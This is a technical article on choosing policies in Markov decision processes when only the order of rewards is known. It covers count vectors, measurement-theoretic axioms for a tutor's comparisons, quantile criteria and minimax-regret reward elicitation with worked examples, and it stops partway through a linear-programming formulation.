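# Eliciting reward functions in Markov decision processes from ordered rewards and a tutor's comparisons

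## Why the order of rewards is not enough to choose a policy

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. It grew out of operations research in the 1950s, and researchers now use it in ecology, economics, healthcare and telecommunications. It is also the standard model for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions.

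Using a Markov decision process requires a number for every reward, and people often cannot provide one. Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier's *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor* gives the example of a doctor who can report that a patient is doing well or is in a critical condition, but is unlikely to agree to put a precise number on either. She can say which condition is better, but two sets of numbers can preserve that order and still lead to opposite decisions.

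### The model

An MDP has finite sets of states and actions. At each step, the decision maker (the agent) is in some state s and picks an action a. The agent then receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened before. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less.

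A policy π is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its value in a state is the discounted sum of rewards that it brings, on average, from that state onward:

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states, so the value is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state at once, and a finite discounted MDP always has one. Its values V∗ solve the Bellman equation, which replaces the prescribed action with the best one:

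V∗(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ]

Value iteration solves the equation by setting every state's value to zero, computing the right-hand side for each state, and repeating the computation with the new values until they barely change. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. Each sweep also takes a maximum over actions, which fails when the rewards have no numerical values because we can't tell which action has the larger total.

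### Why rewards are hard to write down

Transition probabilities are easier to specify than rewards. Weng (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, points out that experiments and statistics can supply the probabilities, whereas it is unclear how to justify choosing one reward value over another. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, trace the difficulty of specifying rewards to three sources.

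People find it extremely hard to quantify how strongly they prefer something, which decision analysts knew long before anyone applied the finding to MDPs. In an example from Weng, a robot has to cross hostile ground. Past observations may be enough to sort the zones into safe, mildly dangerous, dangerous and very dangerous. But they don't show how many mildly dangerous steps are as bad as one very dangerous step, and the robot's route may depend on that number.

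The reward function also has many entries, one for every pair of state and action. Regan and Boutilier tried their method on a small problem of sharing computing resources, with two servers, three units of resource and three levels of demand. Even that problem has 90 states and 10 actions, so its reward function has 900 entries.

The remaining problem is that people confuse reward with value. A reward belongs to a single step, while a value covers everything that the step leads to, so a state can look good because other good states are within reach. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and its score was the number of time steps it spent without hunger. Of these experts,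 53% wrote a reward function whose optimal policy was not the one they intended. The experts typically rated how good each state and action was by itself, whereas a learning algorithm adds the rewards up over time. Someone who gives a high reward for "not thirsty", because drinking makes eating possible, counts the same benefit twice. If the bonus is high enough, the best policy is to stand at the water and keep drinking.

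Most practitioners deal with this by setting the reward by hand, looking at the resulting behaviour, and trying again. In Booth and colleagues' survey of 24 experts, 92% had arrived at their latest reward function that way. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* that this took dozens of adjustments even for a reward function with eight weights. Eleven practitioners tuned the weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, to match an expert's choices between pairs of video clips. Five saw only the total reward that their weights gave each clip. They made 50 adjustments on average, and agents trained with the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices. They averaged 44 adjustments, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts.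 These percentages are rough because the groups were so small.

Reward design is still difficult when language models draft and revise the rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward code, a policy learns from it, and the model rewrites the code based on the outcome. On simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and the human raters found all nine unnatural. A scripted policy that hopped along facing backward scored about as well, so the benchmark's reward had also missed something.

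A policy can be chosen without a person specifying every reward as a number. One way is to infer a reward function from demonstrations, by finding rewards that would make a skilled person's behaviour sensible, but people and machines often do not share the same states and actions. Another is to plan robustly, assuming only that the rewards lie within known limits and choosing the policy that does best in the worst case. According to *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, this often leads to solutions that are too pessimistic. A third is to start from the order of the rewards, which people can give, and ask them for more information only when a decision depends on it.

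### One order, two best policies

Weng uses a two-state example to show why the order of rewards is not enough. The discount factor is 0.5. In state 1, the agent can take action a, which keeps it in state 1, or action b, which keeps it in state 1 or moves it to state 2 with equal probability. The only action in state 2 returns the agent to state 1. Only the order of the rewards is known. Taking b in state 1 earns a big reward, taking a in state 1 earns a small one, and the action in state 2 earns nothing.

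There are two policies to compare, "always a" and "b whenever in state 1". Under the first, the agent collects the reward for (1, a) at every step, and since 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2, its value in state 1 is twice that reward. For the second, write R for the reward of (1, b) and z for the reward in state 2. The value equations are

V(1) = R + 0.25 V(1) + 0.25 V(2)

V(2) = z + 0.5 V(1)

and substituting the second into the first gives V(1) = 1.6R + 0.4z.

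With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for (1, b), (1, a) and state 2, action b is worth 3.2 and action a is worth 2, so b is best. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, the order is the same, but b is worth 16 and a is worth 18, so a is best. Action b always gives a larger immediate reward than a, but it risks a wasted step in state 2. That risk is worth taking when the reward for a is half the reward for b, but not when it is nine tenths, because the agent then gains too little by choosing b.

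With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, the first sweep of value iteration counts only immediate rewards, so b leads a by 10 to 9. The second sweep also counts future rewards, and a overtakes b by 14 to 12.5. A designer who judged each step only by its immediate reward would choose b, which is the confusion that Booth and colleagues saw in their experts.

### How much of the numbering matters

Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant λ and adding a constant c to each doesn't change the ranking of policies. Every policy's value V becomes λV + c/(1 − γ), because the agent receives the extra c at every step whatever it does, and the discounted sum of those additions is c/(1 − γ). Weng states this as a lemma in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (2012). In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues prove a version for preferences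 between any two probability distributions over trajectories (sequences of states and actions).

The lemma has an exception that Weng mentions only in passing and that is easy to miss: it can fail when the process can end. Suppose γ is 0.5, "stop" brings a reward of 1 and ends the process, and "wait" brings 0 and changes nothing. Stopping is worth 1 and waiting forever is worth 0. If we add 2 to both rewards, stopping is worth 3 and waiting forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, so the best policy changes even though the order of the two rewards does not. This happens because ending the process amounts to receiving a reward of zero at every later step, and the constant is not added to those zeros. The lemma applies again if the final state instead loops back to itself and yields its own reward level.

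Without loss of generality, one can subtract the worst reward from all of them and divide by the gap between best and worst, so that the worst becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. If there are only two levels, any two numbers in the right order therefore give the same optimal policies. An example is a task in which some states are equally good goals and all others are equally indifferent. With k levels, from r1 (the worst) to rk (the best), there are k − 2 unknown numbers, each between 0 and 1.

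This is one fewer than in the problem that Shi and Knox (2026) study in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, which is to find the weights of n features whose weighted sum is the reward. Only the overall scale of those weights is arbitrary, so n − 1 unknowns remain. Reward levels can be rescaled too, but they can also be shifted without changing how policies rank, because every step yields exactly one level and all policies therefore collect the same discounted number of rewards.

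In Weng's example k is 3, and a single unknown is left, the middle reward. Call it x.

| Rewards for (1, b), (1, a), state 2 | Value of b | Value of a | Best action in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (x = 0.5) | 3.2 | 2 | b |
| 10, 9, 0 (x = 0.9) | 16 | 18 | a |
| 1, x, 0 | 1.6 | 2x | a if x exceeds 0.8, otherwise b |

The two actions tie when x is exactly 0.8, so choosing a policy only requires knowing whether x is above or below 0.8. A person who could not say whether x is 0.3 or 0.6 could still choose, because both values are below 0.8.

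### The tutor, and what the answers cost

The information has to come from a person. *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Weng and Zanuttini, 2013) calls this person the tutor and assumes that she can help compare sequences of rewards. Her preferences define the true reward values, even though she could not write them down. In experiments, a program usually replaces her and answers using reward values hidden from the planning method.

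A typical question in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* is whether r1 + r3 ≥ 2r2, meaning whether one worst reward and one best reward together are at least as good as two middle ones. In the two-state example, the question becomes whether 1 ≥ 2x. If the tutor says yes, x is at most 0.5 and b is optimal. If she says no, x is between 0.5 and 1, and either action could still be optimal.

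A different question would have settled the choice at once. Counting with discounting, policy b collects the best reward 1.6 times and the worst 0.4 times, a ratio of four to one, while policy a collects the middle reward twice (these tallies are the count vectors of the next section). The planner could therefore ask whether the tutor would rather have five middle rewards, or four of the best and one of the worst. She prefers the five middle rewards exactly when x exceeds 0.8. The planner can work out this question from the transition probabilities and the discount factor, which it already has, without knowing anything about x.

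The tutor's effort depends on how hard the questions are as well as how many there are. One can ask a bound query, such as whether a reward is at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* describes bound queries as potentially hard to answer and comparisons as much less demanding. Regan and Boutilier, who use bound queries, had already pointed out that one can rephrase them as a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. Comparisons can also be hard, because although comparing five rewards with five others is manageable, a real problem may require weighing fractional tallies over a dozen reward levels.

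The planner can also lose value by stopping too soon. Suppose it asks nothing and settles on b. If x is 0.8 or less, this loses nothing, and at worst, with x close to 1, it loses nearly 0.4 out of a possible 2. Settling on a could lose nearly 1.6 out of a possible 1.6. Minimax regret, which minimises the worst possible loss, therefore favours b before the tutor answers any questions. By this criterion, an informative answer can still be of little use. If she says no to the first question above, that rules out half the range of x, but b could still lose nearly 0.4.

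## The ordinal reward model and the assumptions behind it

The tallies behind the decisive question in the two-state example come from the ordinal reward MDP, a general model that Weng introduced in 2011 and extended in 2012. In this model, each state-action pair yields one of k reward levels. The planner knows the order of the levels but not their values, and everything else is as in an ordinary MDP. Since the planner can't add the levels up, it counts them. A tutor's comparisons of those counts can reveal the missing values, but only if her preferences meet several conditions. These conditions are easy to overlook because ordinary MDPs rest on them too.

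### Count vectors and dominance

Suppose a doctor records every week whether a patient is critical, stable or well, and γ is 0.5. One patient is well this week, critical next week and stable from then on. This week counts 1, next week counts 0.5, and all the later weeks together count 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 0.5. This patient's count vector, which lists the totals for each level from worst to best, is (0.5, 0.5, 1). A patient who is stable throughout has the count vector (0, 2, 0). The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 here.

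A policy can lead to many different histories, so its count vector is the average of theirs, weighted by probability. The planner can compute it without listing any histories. It replaces each level ri with the unit vector ei, which has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and solves the usual value equation one entry at a time:

N(s) = e(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) N(s′)

Here e(s, a) is the unit vector for the level that action a yields in state s. This turns the ordinal problem into an MDP with vector rewards. A policy can therefore be described by N1, ..., Nk without assigning numbers to the levels. If the levels are later given values u1, ..., uk, the policy's ordinary value is N1u1 + ... + Nkuk.

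Some choices between policies don't take any either. One count vector dominates another if, for every level, it contains at least as many rewards at that level or above. To see why this is a safe test, write Gi for the count of rewards at level i or above. The value of a policy is then

u1G1 + (u2 − u1)G2 + ... + (uk − uk−1)Gk

G1 is the same for every policy, and none of the differences in brackets is negative. So if one policy's Gi is at least as large as another's for every i, the first policy is at least as good under any values that respect the order. If its Gi is smaller at some level i, it is worse when level i and all levels above it have value 1 and all levels below have value 0. Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance.

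Dominance can't rank the two patients, because the up-and-down course has more well weeks (1 against 0) but fewer weeks that are stable or better (1.5 against 2). If a critical week is worth 0, a stable week x and a well week 1, the up-and-down course is worth 1 + 0.5x and the steady one 2x, so the steady one is better exactly when x is above 2/3. Weng expects dominance to leave too many candidate policies to be a usable rule. Ranking vectors by their count of the best level, and using lower levels only to break ties, would make every pair comparable, but a single best reward would then outweigh a hundred second-best ones.

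### From comparisons to numbers

Weng's 2011 paper gives three axioms that preferences between count vectors must satisfy for reward values to exist. N ≽ N′ means that the tutor finds N at least as good as N′, and N ≻ N′ means that she strictly prefers N.

The tutor's preferences are complete (for any two vectors N and N′, N ≽ N′ or N′ ≽ N) and transitive (if N ≽ N′ and N′ ≽ N″, then N ≽ N″).

They are independent of common parts. Adding the same reward to both sides never changes her preference:

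N ≽ N′ if and only if N + ei ≽ N′ + ei, for every level i

They are Archimedean, meaning that enough repetitions of any advantage, however small, make up for any disadvantage, however large. If N ≻ N′, then for any M and M′ there is a whole number n such that

nN + M ≽ nN′ + M′

Weng proves that these axioms hold if and only if there are numbers u1, ..., uk such that N ≽ N′ exactly when N1u1 + ... + Nkuk ≥ N′1u1 + ... + N′kuk. A tutor whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks count vectors as if she were adding up numerical rewards, even if she never assigns numbers to them herself.

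The proof comes from measurement theory, which studies when comparisons justify assigning numbers. We can assign lengths to rods because laying them end to end works like addition, and enough copies of a short rod will exceed the length of any long one. The three axioms give count vectors the same structure, with vector addition in place of laying end to end. A standard theorem then gives a function φ that agrees with the tutor's preferences and is additive, so that φ(N + N′) = φ(N) + φ(N′). Since N = N1e1 + ... + Nkek, we get φ(N) = N1φ(e1) + ... + Nkφ(ek), where φ(ei) is the reward value ui.

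The proof has two small gaps when counts are discounted. First, the independence axiom adds whole rewards, but discounting produces fractions of them, so the axiom has to allow adding any common vector. Second, additivity determines φ only for rational multiples of a unit vector. The 2012 paper fills the second gap by also assuming that multiplying both vectors by the same positive number leaves the preference unchanged.

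Because of the theorem, we can apply a tutor's answer beyond the two things she compared. If the doctor prefers the steady course to the up-and-down one, then 2x ≥ 1 + 0.5x, so x is at least 2/3 in every other decision too. Each answer gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and Weng and Zanuttini represent all the reward functions that satisfy a set of these inequalities as a polytope, a region with flat faces. If the tutor's preferences break an axiom, the inequality may be false, and the planner will carry the error into decisions she was never asked about.

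Earlier work on planning without numerical rewards lacked such a result. Mitten (1974), in *Preference Order Dynamic Programming*, replaced the numerical objective with preference relations, gave conditions under which step-by-step optimisation still works, and already proposed a dialogue between the decision maker and a computer. Sobel (1975), in *Ordinal Dynamic Programming*, extended the approach to infinite horizons and showed that an optimal policy exists only if some stationary policy (one that uses the same rule at every step) is optimal. Henig (1994), in *Multiattribute Shortest Path Problems*, objected that neither had checked whether such preferences imply a numerical value function. *Analysis of a Preference Order Assembly Line Problem* (1981) gives this objection some support. It found that one such procedure for balancing assembly lines could miss the optimum in general, and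 that ordinary dynamic programming would have been enough for a class of problems where the procedure did work.

### When the arrangement of rewards matters

Before any of the axioms applies, the tutor must accept that a count vector contains everything that matters about a history. With γ at 0.5, a patient who is critical this week and well ever after has the count vector (1, 0, 1), and so does a patient who is well this week and critical ever after. The model requires the doctor to be indifferent between these two histories, and few doctors would be. A higher discount factor separates them but equates others. For any γ of at least 0.5, one critical week now has the same discounted count as some pattern of later critical weeks. If the doctor cares whether bad weeks come in a row, the states and reward levels have to record that.

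Because the model averages over histories, it also can't represent a preference for spreading bad weeks evenly across patients. Suppose one treatment leaves half the patients permanently well and the other half permanently critical, while a second makes every patient well or critical with equal probability each week. Both treatments have the expected count vector (1, 0, 1), so the model values them equally.

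How much must one assume about preferences over time before summed rewards can represent them? Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, start from the expected utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If preferences between lotteries are complete, transitive, independent and continuous, then they amount to maximising the average of some numerical utility. (Continuity plays the part here that the Archimedean axiom plays for counts.) To this they add memorylessness, which requires that what has already happened never changes the ranking of possible futures. One might expect ordinary rewards to follow, but the utility u of a transition t followed by a trajectory τ turns out to be

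u(t, then τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

where m(t) is a positive multiplier that can differ from one transition to the next.

These multipliers permit preferences that no sum of rewards can match. Suppose an aggressive treatment gives a reward of 2 now and multiplies the value of everything afterwards by 0.1, while a mild one gives 1 and leaves later value unchanged. Two possible futures are worth 10 and 9. The aggressive treatment is better by itself, but following it with the better future gives 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, while following the mild treatment with the worse future gives 1 + 9 = 10. To rule this out, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, which forces every multiplier to be 1. They admit that additivity is hard to interpret directly, but one of its consequences is easier to check. When parts of a trajectory are already fixed, each remaining part can be optimised without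 looking at the fixed ones.

A constant discount factor lies between these cases, since it makes every multiplier equal to γ. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives it from an axiom that placing any event before two futures shrinks the difference between them by the same factor. If the factor instead depends on the event, a memoryless optimal policy still exists as long as the values are finite. But elicitation from count vectors fails, because discounting every step by γ gives some rewards the wrong weight in the tutor's inequalities.

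These assumptions are not specific to ordinal rewards. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2024) prove that a reward function on pairs of situation and action can represent a preference over trajectories exactly when the preference depends only on weighted frequencies and meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Weighted frequencies record how often each pair occurs, with each time step given its own weight. Anyone who uses an ordinary reward function therefore also assumes that behaviour can be judged by these frequencies alone.

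### Preferences that refuse trade-offs

The Archimedean axiom fails when one outcome is so bad that nothing can make up for it. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) gives the example of a hospital in which no number of cured patients should compensate for a death. Suppose the levels are dead, ill and well, and the doctor always prefers fewer deaths and looks at well weeks only to break ties. An extra well week is an advantage, but no number of extra well weeks makes up for one extra death. No finite reward values can represent this preference, because the gap between dead and ill would have to exceed every multiple of the gap between ill and well.

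Without continuity, one number per level isn't enough. Hausner showed in 1954 that utilities then become vectors in lexicographic order, where the first entries decide the comparison and later entries only break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two entries suffice under a simple condition they call Safety First, which says that any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. The first entry then tracks the probability of staying safe, and the second tracks the expected utility if the outcome is safe.

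Planning is still possible without continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that every finite lexicographic MDP has a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, provided that all the entries are discounted. The theorem doesn't directly cover their Safety First model, which leaves the probability of disaster undiscounted. They also concede that objectives which allow no trade-off may be uncommon in practice. For example, a doctor may accept a tiny surgical risk to relieve severe pain.

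In a single known MDP, a large finite penalty can often replace an infinite one. Take γ = 0.95, so that every count vector adds up to 20, and suppose that policies with different discounted counts of death differ in that count by at least 0.001. If well is worth 1 more than ill, spending weeks well rather than ill can add at most 20 to a policy's value, so a gap of more than 20,000 between dead and ill is enough to put survival first. On a scale from 0 to 1, that places ill above 0.99995. The model can still represent this preference, but elicitation takes longer. Even if each question halves the range of the unknown value, the planner could need 15 answers to establish that ill is above 0.99995.

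Safety limits break the independence axiom instead. Suppose the doctor will accept at most one discounted critical week and, within that limit, wants as many well weeks as possible. The up-and-down and steady courses both meet the limit, so she prefers the up-and-down one. If each course had one more critical week, only the steady one would meet the limit, so her preference would reverse. Constrained MDPs, which maximise one objective subject to limits on others, have this structure. Their optimal policies may have to choose actions at random and may depend on the starting state.

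Colaço Carr and colleagues show that, in problems with a finite horizon, a deterministic optimal policy exists whenever preferences are complete, transitive and consistent. Consistency is a one-way form of independence. If lottery B is at least as good as lottery A, mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportions never makes the mixture with A strictly better. A strict tie-breaking rule and a preference that treats some risks as unacceptable are both consistent, although no reward function can represent either. Completeness and transitivity alone are not enough. In the paper's counterexample, an action counts as bad when the agent judges plans from the start but as good once a particular first step has occurred, so no policy can be best at both moments.

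Optimal policies can therefore exist even when reward values do not. This is of limited help to a planner that relies on a tutor, because without reward values her answer about one pair of count vectors no longer constrains her answers about other pairs in the same way.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

A natural way of comparing count vectors violates transitivity, even though transitivity looks like the safest of the axioms. One could draw a reward at random from each vector and prefer the vector more likely to give the better reward. Weng adapts an example with five levels in which the resulting preferences form a cycle.

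| Vector | r1 (worst) | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 51 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

A beats B whenever A yields r4, which is 51% of the time. B beats C whenever C yields r2, which is also 51% of the time. But C beats A 74% of the time (0.49 + 0.51 × 0.49 ≈ 0.74), because C yields r5 in 49% of draws, which always wins, and r2 in the other 51%, which wins whenever A yields r1. A tutor who compares vectors this way isn't being careless, yet no reward values fit her three answers, because A would have to be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. The wording of a query therefore matters. "Which of these would you rather have in total?" prompts her to weigh everything up, while "Which is usually better?" can lead her to these cyclic answers.

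Averaging removes the circle but creates another problem. Zap and colleagues score each action by its average chance of beating the alternatives. In tests on standard simulated tasks, their programs performed comparably to numerical ones on several problems. Applied to the three vectors, their score is about 0.39 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.61 for C, so C wins. If A is not available, however, B beats C by 0.51 to 0.49. The choice between B and C therefore depends on whether A is available, even though A would not be chosen.

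Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, accept circular preferences and change the meaning of "optimal". In their Markov decision contest, a preference margin measures how strongly one pair of state and action is preferred to another. The optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on average. If the margin is a difference between two rewards, the contest reduces to an ordinary MDP. Other margins are circular, for example when one robot movement counts as better than another if it is better on two out of three features. Preferences can also become circular when a group decides between each pair of options by majority vote, even if the group is only three people and each of them ranks the options consistently. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it applies to any planner that treats a committee as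 its tutor.

The solution may have to be random. If the choices are A, B and C, and the margin is the chance of winning minus one half, the optimal mixture is about 92% B and 4% each of A and C. B gets most of the weight because it loses to A only narrowly, while A loses heavily to C. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a stationary randomised policy is always enough, and that a linear program can find one in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. Their results concern long-run averages instead of discounted sums, and assume that every stationary deterministic policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. They also need the size of the margin for every pair, which a tutor's yes or no does not provide.

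### Beating a reference point

Weng also offers two ways to choose a policy without a tutor. One is to fix a count vector as a reference point and maximise the chance that a reward drawn at random from the policy is at least as good as one drawn from the reference. Dividing each count vector by its total gives the share of each reward. The up-and-down course has shares of 0.25 critical, 0.25 stable and 0.5 well, while the steady course is all stable.

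Suppose the reference is a typical patient on the current treatment, with shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for critical, stable and well weeks. A critical week matches or beats the reference with probability 0.2, a stable week with probability 0.7, and a well week always. The up-and-down course scores 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.725, which is higher than the steady course's 0.7. If the reference has shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 instead, a stable week scores 0.9, so the steady course scores 0.9 and the up-and-down course scores only 0.775.

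Because every vector is compared with the same reference, preferences can't be circular, and any standard MDP method can find the best policy. For the first reference, the probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 1 serve as the rewards. Rescaling so that critical is 0 and well is 1 gives an x of 0.625 for the first reference and 0.875 for the second, on either side of 2/3, where the two courses tie. Choosing a reference therefore sets the reward values, and Weng acknowledges that this only moves the difficulty to the choice of reference. The advantage is that a reference can mean more than a bare number. It might be an acceptable route for a robot, or the recorded play of a good human player in a strategy game.

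Conversely, by Weng's argument, a designer who spaces the rewards evenly for lack of a better idea is maximising the chance of beating a reference in which all levels are equally common. This choice of reference is an assumption that the designer may have no reason to make.

### Maximising a quantile

The other way is to fix a probability τ and maximise the corresponding reward level, called the τ-quantile. The τ-quantile of a count vector is the lowest level such that at least a share τ of the rewards lies at or below it, so τ = 0.5 gives the median. Setting τ to 0.05 means maximising the level that the policy reaches or exceeds 95% of the time, which is cautious but less extreme than planning for the worst case.

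Every quantile of the steady course is "stable". The 0.2-quantile of the up-and-down course is "critical", because a quarter of its weeks are critical. Its 0.6-quantile is "well". A decision maker who sets τ at 0.2 therefore chooses the steady course, and one who sets it at 0.6 chooses the up-and-down course. At 0.5, the quantile of the up-and-down course falls on the boundary between "stable" and "well", so the decision maker also has to say which one counts.

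Quantiles use only the order of the levels, so they don't introduce reward values, even implicitly. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) says the resulting preferences are also more robust than those based on averages. Weng proves that, for a given starting state, some stationary, deterministic policy has the best quantile. The planner can find it with a short series of linear programs. It starts at the worst level and moves up, solving a program at each level to find the policy with the fewest rewards at or below that level. The search stops at the first level where this minimum makes up a share of at least τ, and that level is the best quantile any policy can reach.

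But the best policy can change with the starting state. In an example of Weng's, policy π yields 48% worst and 52% best rewards from a state s, so its median is the best level. Policy π′ yields 38% worst and 62% middle rewards, so its median is the middle level, and π is preferred. A state one step earlier leads to s half the time and otherwise to rewards that are 60% worst and 40% middle. Starting there, and ignoring the reward for the first step, π yields 54% worst rewards, so its median is the worst level. π′ yields 49% worst and 51% middle rewards, so its median is still the middle level, and π′ is preferred.

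An agent that starts in the earlier state and plans to follow π′ would want to switch to π on reaching s. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) warns that, with such preferences, deciding afresh at each step can produce a dominated result. An agent that commits to its original plan avoids this, but someone has to decide which starting state to plan for.

Two policies can also have the same quantile even when one dominates the other. A policy with 19% worst and 81% middle rewards has the same median as one with 51% middle and 49% best. Weng suggests breaking such ties by maximising the share of rewards above the quantile, which would pick the second policy here.

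## Minimax regret and questions about single rewards

Reference points and quantiles require no questions to the tutor, but they settle her trade-offs by a rule that she may not accept. In Regan and Boutilier's 2009 method, the planner asks her about one reward at a time. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for every reward r(s, a) and narrows them with bound queries ("is r(s, a) at least b?"). It stops when the limits are tight enough that its policy can't be much worse than the best one, whatever the true rewards are. In the published tests, most of the rewards were still known only imprecisely at that point.

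### Regret, maximum regret and minimax regret

Let C be the admissible reward set, meaning all the reward functions that fit the limits and the answers so far. Write V(π, r) for the value of policy π from the starting state when the reward function is r. The regret of π under r is what the agent loses by following π instead of the best policy for r:

Regret(π, r) = max over π′ of V(π′, r) − V(π, r)

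The planner doesn't know r, so it looks at the largest loss that C allows:

MR(π) = max over r in C of Regret(π, r)

Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy achieves:

MMR(C) = min over π of MR(π)

Minimax regret amounts to a game in which the planner picks a policy, and then an adversary picks the reward function and rival policy that maximize the planner's regret. If the minimax regret is zero, the planner's policy is optimal for the true rewards, even though they are still unknown.

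The method can use the order of the rewards but doesn't need it. The order is a set of linear inequalities (r1 ≤ r2, r2 ≤ r3 and so on), as are the answers to bound queries, so C is a polytope with or without the order. Minimax regret also works when other parts of the model are uncertain. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies it to a finite list of MDPs that can differ in transition probabilities and starting states as well as rewards.

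### The two-state example with bound queries

In the two-state example, b is worth 1.6 and a is worth 2x. Before any questions, the regret of choosing b is therefore at most 0.4 (when x is 1), and the regret of choosing a is at most 1.6 (when x is 0).

The planner can do better by mixing a and b than by following either alone. If it follows a with probability 0.2 and b with probability 0.8, it loses 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 on average when x is 1 and 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 when x is 0. Changing the probabilities would increase one of these losses, so the minimax regret is 0.32. In general, if b can lose at most D and a at most E, the best probability of following a is D/(D + E) and the minimax regret is DE/(D + E). *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same formula in a proof that minimising regret is computationally hard when the uncertainty set can be any polytope.

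The planner can carry out the mixture by tossing a biased coin once at the start, or by choosing a with probability about 0.24 on each visit to state 1. The two probabilities differ because an agent following b spends less time in state 1. In both cases, the average loss is at most 0.32. But if the coin picks a and x turns out to be 0, the agent loses the full 1.6.

Suppose the planner asks whether x is at least 0.5. If the tutor says no, b is optimal and the regret is 0. If she says yes, the maximum regret is 0.6 for a and still 0.4 for b, so mixing a and b gives a minimax regret of 0.24. Without mixing, it would stay at 0.4.

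If the planner keeps halving the range, a tutor whose x is 0.82 has to answer four questions:

| Question | Answer | Remaining range of x | Weight on a | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Is x at least 0.5? | yes | 0.5 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Is x at least 0.75? | yes | 0.75 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Is x at least 0.875? | no | 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Is x at least 0.8125? | yes | 0.8125 to 0.875 | 1 | 0 |

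A planner that tolerates a loss of 0.1 can stop after at most two questions, whatever x is. Reducing the loss to zero takes more questions the closer x is to 0.8, where the two policies have equal value. For x = 0.801, it takes eight questions to separate two policies whose values differ by 0.002. This is a good reason to stop at a small regret instead of insisting on the optimum.

### Why not maximise the worst-case value?

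Robust planning usually maximises the worst-case value, a criterion called maximin. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that when rewards are uncertain and the set of possible rewards is closed and bounded, some stationary policy is always optimal for this criterion, although it may have to choose actions at random.

Maximin handles the third row of the table badly. The range of x is 0.75 to 1, so a is worth at least 1.5 and b is worth 1.6. Maximin chooses b, even though b could earn 0.4 less than a, while a could earn at most 0.1 less than b. This happens because maximin ranks policies by what each earns in its own worst case, without considering what the alternatives would earn there.

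The best worst-case value is also a poor guide to asking questions. It is 1.6 before the first question and stays there after the first and second yes, so it does not reflect any progress. Minimax regret falls from 0.32 to 0.24 after the first yes and to 0.08 after the second. It is also the most that further questions could gain, so the planner can use it to decide whether they are worth the tutor's time.

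### How the planner computes it

Maximin is easier to compute than minimax regret. To see why, we can describe a policy by its visitation frequencies f(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. (Adding up the frequencies of all state-action pairs that yield the same reward level gives the count vector.) The value of the policy is the sum of f(s, a)r(s, a) over all pairs, written f · r.

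For a fixed policy, the regret is largest at a corner of C. With one unknown there are two corners, x = 0 and x = 1, and the planner can check both. With 900 separate intervals there are 2^900 corners, so it can't list them all.

Regan and Boutilier's solution is to add corners only as they become relevant. A master linear program keeps a short list of reward functions ri, each with its best policy gi, and finds the policy f with the smallest regret δ against that list:

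minimise δ subject to δ ≥ gi · ri − f · ri for every i on the list

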